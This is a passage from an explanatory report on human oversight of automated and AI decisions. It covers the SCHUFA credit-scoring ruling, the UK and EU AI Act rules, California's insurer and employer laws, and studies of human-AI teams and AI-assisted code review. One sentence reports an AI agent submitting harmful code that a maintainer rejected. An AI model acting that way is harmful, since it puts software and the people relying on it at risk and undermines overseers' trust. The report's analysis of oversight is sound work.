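The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. The ruling relied on a German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of how the banks used it. The same score might not count if banks treated it as one consideration among many.

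The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. But the judgment didn't ban credit scoring. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allows it.

Suppose two loan officers each sign the decisions on 1,000 applications, 200 of which have scores below the lender's usual cutoff.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
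|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applications refused | 196 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other applications approved | 780 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| All decisions that match the score | 97.6% | 90% |
| Low scores that led to refusal | 98% | 50% |

Officer A refuses 98% of the applicants with low scores, so the score probably counts as the decision in the court's sense, even though she signed every file. Officer B also agrees with the score 90% of the time, but mostly because most applicants have good scores. She refuses only half of those with low scores, so it would be much harder to argue that the score decides.

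The court didn't set a percentage. Agreeing with the score 98% of the time doesn't prove that Officer A isn't thinking, because an officer who read every file carefully might agree with an accurate score that often. The lender could test this by hiding the score from her on a random sample of files. If she still refused 98% of the low-scoring applicants, her own judgment would explain the agreement. If she refused only 60%, seeing the score would account for about 38 refusals in every 100 such applications.

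The rate would be a bad target for a regulator to set, because a lender could lower it by telling Officer A to approve 60 low-scoring applicants at random. The score would then have less influence, but she would exercise no more judgment than before.

It isn't clear how far the judgment reaches. The court stressed that the case involved three parties, which is why OQ couldn't get an explanation. This part of the reasoning is weaker for a lender that calculates its own scores, because it has the information an applicant wants. A hiring test from an outside supplier is more like SCHUFA's score, if the employer rejects nearly everyone who does badly on it.

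### Britain lets software decide more often

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it loosened this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, an organization can leave most significant decisions to software without needing one of the three exceptions. The organization must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

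The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision came from profiling. This makes it harder to pass off a routine sign-off as a human decision, even though Britain has made automation easier. Lenders also have less reason to pretend that a person decided, since they can now automate openly.

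Reviewing only the decisions that people contest gives officers more time for each case. An officer who must decide 1,000 applications in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each. If software decides and 50 applicants object, she has 48 minutes for each objection, enough to read the file and telephone the applicant.

The drawback is that people may not object. American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 98,000, according to figures from California state senator Josh Becker in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Many of the other denials may have been correct, or too small to be worth disputing. But if even one denial in ten was wrong, customers appealed at most 2% of the wrong ones.

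### What the EU's AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the design of AI software as well as its use. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring.

The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output in a particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, how independently the system acts and where it is used. The developer can build them into the product or specify them for the organization that uses it to carry out.

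Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to make each decision. Someone who watches the system and can step in may be enough, so the duty is often closer to having a human on the loop. Biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, is an exception. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions for some police and border uses.

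The Act also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness may not help much. Lyell's medical students had been warned that the prescribing software made mistakes, and they still missed most of the errors it failed to flag.

Overseers also need suitable ways to intervene. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that reviewing a system is pointless if the reviewer cannot act on what they find. He distinguishes several kinds of intervention, from rejecting one result to changing a rule for a class of future cases. Suppose a loan officer notices that a score is always too low for people who have recently moved from abroad. Article 14 requires that she be able to overrule each bad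 score, but not that she be able to correct the rule that produces them. Herrmann thinks intervention should be rare, and that an organization whose staff constantly have to correct a system should reconfigure or replace it.

Organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained how to do this or who the person should be. She mentions a report that several contractors hired to grade an AI company's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how appointed reviewers can leave the review to AI.

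Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works, because it hasn't taken effect. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026 postponed this to December 2, 2027 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028. The campaign group EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments also weakened the Act's provisions on AI literacy, meaning how well staff understand the systems they use.

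### California's rules for insurers and employers

Before a health insurer pays for a treatment, it may check whether the patient medically needs it. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. The law reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

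This definition is more specific than Article 22's, because it covers who decides and what that person must consider. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can probably let software approve straightforward requests, although the next sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. It makes sense to be stricter about denials, because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

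The insurer must give the patient its reasons in writing, including the criteria it used, and explain how to file a grievance. It must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. The law sets maximum times for a decision, generally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum. If an insurer gave each physician 300 files in an eight-hour day, she would have 96 seconds for each. She might struggle to show that she had considered a patient's history in that time, but someone would first have to find out how long she took.

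California's newer law, SB 947, concerns dismissals. It became law on September 30, 2026, and will apply from July 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in 2025. Before SB 947 was signed, its sponsor's office claimed in California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the United States.

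The text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer may rely "primarily" on one, a term the law doesn't define, but must then have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the decision, and how to contact someone who can tell her more.

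The reviewer can use evidence such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. But she can also use the same data that the software used, which limits what she can catch. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because he was idle for two hours a day. If the software added up his hours wrongly, the reviewer can find the error in his scanner records, just as Allegheny County's hotline workers could look up the records their tool had missed. But if the scanner was broken, its records will also show him as idle, and the reviewer will have to ask the packer or his supervisor to learn that he wasn't.

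Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier versions also covered "deactivation", when a gig company cuts a driver or courier off from its app, and several would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

### An explanation, a hearing and somebody to answer

These laws make the most sense if they serve purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a loan, a treatment or a job usually wants to know why and who is responsible, and to have a chance to object.

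The claim to an explanation is strong, as OQ's case shows, but it doesn't strictly require a human to make the decision. A law could require SCHUFA to disclose the most important factors in its scores and leave the decision to software. A person may still help, because someone who has to sign and defend a refusal has a reason to find out what it was based on. But if that person only repeats the score, the applicant learns nothing new.

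A hearing needs a person more, at least for now. Ji argues that people concerned about human oversight focus too much on whether the professional judges well, and too little on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Listening can also make decisions more accurate. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong, and a reviewer who saw only that data might never have discovered this. A hearing requires somebody with the power to change the result, but it can take place after software has made an initial decision. The need for a hearing therefore supports the British approach as well as a ban on automated decisions, provided that people know they can object and can do so easily.

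Accountability is a better reason to have a person decide beforehand. Unlike software, a physician who denies a treatment can lose her licence after a complaint. Under SB 1120, the patient's own doctor can also phone her and argue. The insurer can face a penalty whether a person or software decides, but a penalty on a large company may not make anyone look carefully at one patient's case.

Legitimacy is harder to assess. A refusal from a person may seem more acceptable or less degrading, even if a score would have been more accurate. But that benefit depends on the person actually making the decision. If applicants accept Officer A's refusals because they think she weighed their circumstances, they may feel cheated when they learn that she follows the score 98% of the time.

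### What Green and Elish object to

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasize that officials may depart from its advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful." Green found that all three approaches rely on abilities people mostly lack. Research suggests that people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and may make its advice worse when they depart from it. Requiring meaningful involvement doesn't solve this, because even a well-trained official with full authority may be unable to recognize bad advice.

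Green also objects that oversight policies can do harm by making a poor tool look safe. A government that would hesitate to let a faulty risk score determine who goes to jail may accept it if a judge has the final say. Vendors and agencies can then answer criticism of the tool by pointing to the judge. If the judge corrects few of the tool's errors, the policy has helped get a bad tool adopted without making it much safer.

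M.C. Elish, who described the "liability sponge" mentioned earlier with Tim Hwang, developed the idea further in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the situation and made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, even though somebody else had designed the panel that misled them.

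A physician who reviews 300 denials a day could be in a similar position. If she misses an error, the treating doctor will have her name and telephone number, but not those of the manager who set her workload or the engineer who wrote the software. The provision that makes her answerable can therefore direct the complaint to the wrong person.

### Putting the duty on the institution

Defenders of these laws can reply that people sometimes do correct a tool's errors. Allegheny County's hotline workers investigated many families whose displayed scores were too low, and in ScreenTrustCAD, adding a radiologist to the AI would have found a few more cancers. Green's evidence shows that a government can't assume human oversight works, not that it never works. Unreliable reviewers are also less of a problem at a hearing, because the applicant may point out the error herself.

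Elish's argument supports giving reviewers enough time and authority to do the job, and holding the company responsible if it doesn't provide them. It doesn't support simply removing the person. Without the physician, a patient might find that the insurer, the software company and the hospital all blamed each other.

Green goes further and proposes institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. If officials couldn't recognize the tool's errors in a test, the agency would have to change its plan or do without the tool. This would be slower than appointing a reviewer, and an agency might produce a long document that nobody reads, but it would put the burden of proof on the organization that chose the tool.

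The AI Act requires public bodies and certain companies, including lenders, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights and to describe how they will oversee it. EDRi reports that the 2026 amendments kept this requirement, but worries that organizations will reuse their data protection assessments and overlook other rights. SB 1120 requires insurers to let regulators inspect their software and to review its performance periodically. Regulators can fine insurers that break the rules.

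SB 947 also places its duties on the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because a dismissed worker has no access to the employer's records. The employer, not the supervisor who did the review, pays the penalty of $500 per violation.

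Whether a $500 penalty deters employers depends on how often they get caught. If a proper review takes a supervisor two hours and her time costs $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100. The expected penalty exceeds that saving only if the state detects more than one violation in five. A large employer would risk more than this calculation suggests, because a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees once the state brings a case.

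Neither Californian law requires a company to measure how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch. An insurer could do this by adding 50 fictional files with wrong recommendations to a physician's usual work. If she corrected ten of them, *w* in the earlier formula would be 0.2. To find out whether she was careless or had too little time, the insurer could repeat the test with ten minutes per file instead of 96 seconds. If she then caught 35, the workload it had given her would be the main reason she missed so many in the first test.

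## How a human final decision changes what an AI tool is worth

California's health insurers have to pay a clinician to consider every denial, however good their software becomes. This requirement affects what the software is worth to them. The clinician may correct the software's recommendations or make them worse, which changes how many decisions are right. The review also takes time, which limits how many decisions an insurer can make in a day.

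### What a person gets out of a tool

If a person makes the final decision, a tool is worth the difference between her results with it and her results without it. If the tool decides by itself, it is worth the difference between its results and her results without it. The table gives both values for the hotel-review and bird experiments described earlier, and for a trial of GPT-4 (a 2023 AI model) that Margondai and colleagues cite.

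| Task | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool | Tool's worth if the person decides | Tool's worth if it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | +18 points |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | −8 points |
| Doctors' diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 points | +18 points |

Replacing people with the bird software would make results worse, because people are better at the task. But a person who can overrule the software scores nine points higher with it than without it. The doctors scored only two points higher with GPT-4, and that difference could be due to chance. The trial measured diagnostic reasoning, not patient outcomes, so it doesn't show that a hospital should have let GPT-4 decide. But a hospital can't tell how much a model will help its doctors from the model's score on its own.

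The earlier formula also gives the value of an upgrade. If *r* and *w* stay the same, each point of accuracy the tool gains raises the pair's accuracy by only *r* − *w* points. For the person in the first worked example, *r* − *w* was 0.45, so when her tool improved by eight points, her own results improved by only 3.6 points. If she had trusted the better tool so much more that she caught a fifth of its errors instead of half, her results would have improved by 3.0 points.

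### Hundreds of experiments pooled

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find the typical result. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of ten, a *g* of 0.53 would mean that people working with AI average 75.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, 75.3 is higher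 than the scores of about 70% of the people working alone.

In the 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The pattern is the same in the October 2026 successor by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

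The average gain over people alone comes from 1,955 results in 451 experiments. There is much less evidence for the average shortfall against AI alone (171 results from 54 experiments), because most experiments didn't test whether the AI would have done better without the person.

The performance of the person or the tool alone, whichever is better, is also a demanding standard. The researchers identified the better one after seeing the results, but a hospital has to choose beforehand. And when the two are about equally good, taking the higher of two uncertain scores slightly overstates the standard.

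AI agents did most of the work for the successor, including searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different family repeat some of the decisions, and its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. Some mistakes probably remain, but they would have to be heavily biased in one direction to produce a pattern that people had already found by hand in 2024.

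Results vary widely between experiments. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 93.8% for the 2026 shortfall. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular tool. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Confirmation bias* that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022 and 2023.

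### Who is better to begin with

Much of the variation in results in the 2024 review depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The pair outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still much better than the people alone (*g* = 0.74).

The accuracy formula explains part of this, because a better tool makes fewer mistakes for a person to correct. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that skill matters too, because people who are good at a task may be better at judging when to trust the tool.

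People may also put in less effort when the tool is good. Margondai and colleagues describe a field experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical cases and identified a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage discourages people from correcting the AI. They also found that a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone despite automation bias, provided that they tend to make different mistakes.

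A person's advantage may also be temporary. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy helps only while people can answer questions the model can't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

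In the 2024 review, pairing a person with an AI worked better for creating something than for choosing between options. On creative tasks, the pair did slightly better than either member alone (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results this could be chance. On decision tasks, the pair did worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.27). A person writing a report can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and one of the two answers then had to be discarded.

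### What laboratory tasks leave out

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review to see what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people did 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

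Without feedback, pairs tended to do worse than their better member (*g* = −0.17). With feedback, they tended to do slightly better (*g* = 0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people had feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Explanations may make any answer more persuasive, while feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

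An experienced radiologist might do better than these participants because she has had years to learn which of her software's marks to ignore. But many professionals, much like the participants, lack timely feedback on their decisions. The hiring managers described earlier generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years.

Laboratory tasks can also take away the person's main advantage, which is having information the AI lacks. If an experimenter gives both the same image, the person can't add the kind of detail a child-protection worker gets from a caller. But the mid-Atlantic bail judges and the car-parts merchants were making real decisions, and on average they also did worse than the software. The average shortfall probably isn't just a product of artificial tasks, though its measured size may be wrong.

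### Asking a second person instead of showing the advice

An organization can sometimes get more value from the same model by changing when people see its answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

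They compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

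The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received correct advice in such cases accepted it only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, advised people kept their own answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

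The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and a tool. If each person is right with probability *p*, the tool is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the vote is

p² + 2p(1 − p)·a.

With people who are right 80% of the time and a tool that is right 90% of the time, this gives 92.8%, which is better than any of the three. The vote beats the tool alone when

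a < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

When two people who are each right 80% of the time vote with an AI tool, the vote is less accurate than the tool alone if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. In one of the datasets, people judged hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula predicts that the vote would be right only about 69% of the time.

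So the procedure needs people who are reasonably good at the task without help and who make different mistakes from the AI. The tie-breakers' 47% suggests that they often made the same mistakes, probably because cases that software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to AI advice. The procedure added a second person whenever the first disagreed with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases depending on the dataset, while the advised person always worked alone. Some of the 4.45 points may come simply from having a second opinion. Because the researchers recombined old answers, their tie-breakers didn't know they were settling a dispute. In a hospital, a senior doctor would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed, which might make her more careful, or reluctant to contradict the colleague. Britain's EDITH trial should help here,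 because one of its groups uses a similar arrangement for mammograms.

The extra opinions may cost less than they seem to if less experienced staff judge every case and senior staff judge only the disputed ones. The least accurate third of people gained the most from the procedure, improving by eight points over ordinary advice, while the most accurate third improved by 1.9 points.

### Giving the tool only the cases it handles well

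The other way to get more out of a model is to let it decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest without it. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, 700 are simple and 300 are difficult. The tool is right on 99% of the simple cases and 75% of the difficult ones, while a person is right on 95% and 85%.

| | Simple cases right | Difficult cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 693 | 225 | 918 |
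| Person alone | 665 | 255 | 920 |
| Tool decides simple cases, person decides the rest | 693 | 255 | 948 |

Dividing the cases gives 28 more correct decisions than the person would make alone, and she looks at only 300 cases. All of that gain comes from knowing which cases are simple. If the organization picked the other 700 cases at random, it would get about 919 right in total.

The organization therefore has to be able to sort the cases before anyone knows the answers. The car-parts retailer could have sorted its products by whether sales were growing, and the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial sorted images by the software's risk score. Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a rule for combining a person and an AI generally can't outperform both if it considers only their overall accuracy.

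Delegation also assumes that the tool stays reliable on the cases it receives, so someone has to judge a sample of them again to check. And it assumes that the person handles difficult cases as well when she sees nothing else all day as she did when they were mixed with simple ones. She might concentrate better because every case matters, or she might tire sooner and lose her sense of what a normal case looks like.

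Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. On average, the human-AI pairs in those three did better than either member alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is also compatible with a substantial loss. In the 2026 successor, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with people alone and with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues examined many such features without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so they treat this association as a hypothesis for new experiments.

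### Twelve minutes of checking

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. If software drafts it instantly but a person needs 12 minutes to check the draft before signing it, she can finish five reports an hour instead of one. Faster software can't raise that number, because drafting already takes no time. In general, if a task took *T* minutes by hand and now takes *d* minutes of drafting and *v* minutes of review, the work goes T/(d + v) times as fast, which can never exceed T/v.

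Better drafts don't raise the limit by themselves either, because the person still has to check each draft to know whether it is good. Checking a perfect draft takes her the same 12 minutes as checking a slightly flawed one. Bad drafts slow her down. If she has to throw away one in ten and write the report herself, the average report takes 18 minutes, and the gain falls from fivefold to 3.3-fold.

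This is why claims about drafting speed can mislead. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that the AutoIND system cut the time to draft applications for drug trials by about 97%, which makes drafting about 33 times as fast. Experts still have to correct the terminology and make sure the application is complete. If that work took a quarter as long as drafting did before AutoIND, and takes the same amount of time now, the whole job is only about 4.5 times as fast. Margondai and colleagues object similarly to the popular claim that AI models do professional tasks a hundred times faster than people, because it leaves out the time people spend specifying the task and checking the result.

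The limit can be much tighter if the person who checks the work isn't the person who used to write it. The Straits Times mentions that Amazon reportedly requires more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level ones. If a senior engineer can spare two hours a day for this and each change takes her 12 minutes, she can approve ten changes a day. If her junior colleagues were already writing ten a day by hand, a tool that lets them write 50 doesn't help the team finish more.

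An organization could remove the limit by not checking, so it needs to know what checking is worth. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error and the reviewer catches half of them. If each review takes twelve minutes, reviewers prevent one error per 240 minutes of work on average, so checking saves time only if a missed error would take longer than that to put right. A clumsy sentence plainly wouldn't, but a security hole might. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a software project's maintainer had rejected harmful code from an AI agent.

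Time spent checking also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch half of the errors. Recchia and colleagues had people check an AI model's answers by researching them online. Doing this made people more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### A company that set out to double its output

Software companies are a good place to test the limit, because their systems record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it went in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the product. A colleague normally reviews each one before it goes in.

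The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased pull requests about 1.5-fold by the end. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

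Meanwhile, the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growing total.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
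| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by only about a tenth per reviewer, while reviews without comments nearly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose ninefold. By the end, automated reviewers were checking about 84% of all pull requests. If the company had insisted on a written human review of every change, it would have needed far more review than its staff were providing, and it probably wouldn't have doubled its output.

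It's less clear that the reviewers had run out of time. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after, and an engineer could probably manage more than that. Reviewers may have had other priorities, or found little to say about the extra changes. Comments also don't fully measure care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others by the same developer in the same month, even when they were similar in size. They received slightly more comments but didn't go through more rounds of correction. This suggests that reviewers needed more time to feel sure of the AI's code, although the AI's changes may also have been more complicated.

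The lighter review doesn't seem to have caused obvious failures at the company. Developers later had to reverse about the same share of changes as before, and they weren't noticeably more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. On those measures, the missing reviews would have caught little. But reversals don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The researchers regard their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slow one.

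### From written code to released software

Customers can't use a proposed code change, or pull request, until it is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

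Developers with all these tools released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. Under the standard formula, doubling the AI's contribution would raise output by about 21% if AI and people contributed equally to begin with. Unlimited AI would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

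Review is one of those human bottlenecks, but it can't be the only one. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, a lower figure for releases than MIT Sloan's. A 2.8-fold increase in commits shrank to 1.65-fold for pull requests and to 1.2-fold or 1.3-fold for releases. A colleague normally reviews code after the developer has opened a pull request, so most of the gain had disappeared before review began.

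Some of the early loss may not be real, because an agent might write 50 lines where a person would have written ten, or save its work more often, without getting more done. Some of the loss may come from developers reading and testing the agent's code before showing it to anyone. The 12-minute limit applies to this review too, but a company couldn't speed it up by hiring more reviewers or relaxing its approval rules.

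The benefit of AI also depends on the age of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. The company's review rules presumably covered both. Older code may be harder for AI to work with because it uses older technology or depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. Developers also needed time to learn, and their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and nearly doubled only after about nine months.

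Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Review before release can't explain why use didn't rise. Faster approval would have put more apps in front of the same customers, who apparently didn't want more of them.

A company could measure how much its review rules slow releases by relaxing them in half of its teams, chosen at random. Automated reviewers would approve minor changes in those teams while people still reviewed everything in the rest, and the company would compare how much each half released. Engineers could then check a random sample of the changes that only software had approved, to see what human reviewers had been catching.

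## Predictions that people will stay, and cases in which they left

A company that stops requiring human review of minor software changes assumes that nobody needs to approve each one. But many practitioners expect people to keep approving serious decisions in their own fields. Their predictions are hard to compare because "people will stay in the loop" can mean that today's rules require it, that AI won't become good enough to decide alone, or that people should decide however good AI becomes.

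A new law can make a description of the rules out of date, and a good trial can refute a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Data alone can't refute a view of what ought to happen, but people who hold such a view can say what would change their minds.

### What practitioners expect

In March 2025, George Lee of Goldman Sachs told Axios that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work, because of "the probabilistic nature of the technology". Allan Thygesen, chief executive of Docusign, said systems "must be built with checkpoints for human experience and judgment". Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, was less sure, pointing out that "not all humans are trustworthy".

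Mike Kazmier is head of AI at Banyan Software, which buys and runs software companies. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, he says there is zero chance that enterprises will let AI run completely by itself. He compares AI agents to brilliant five-year-olds who occasionally run in front of a car. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, expects his company to "delegate more" as it comes to trust its agents. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says "human in the loop" is a meaningless phrase in companies that give the person no real authority. If Leiva is right, people could stay in the loop, as predicted, without deciding anything.

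Yousu Chen said in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) that the biggest obstacle to adopting machine learning in electricity was a lack of confidence in the technology. Doctors have made stronger claims. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that only licensed practitioners should renew prescriptions, because each renewal needs clinical judgment. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in October that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people. "I don't think they can meet that burden," he added, as quoted in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

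The broadest evidence comes from *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), for which Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields such as telecoms, defence, banking, energy and government in March and April 2026. Almost all agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, but many expected a move to a human on the loop, who supervises instead of approving each decision.

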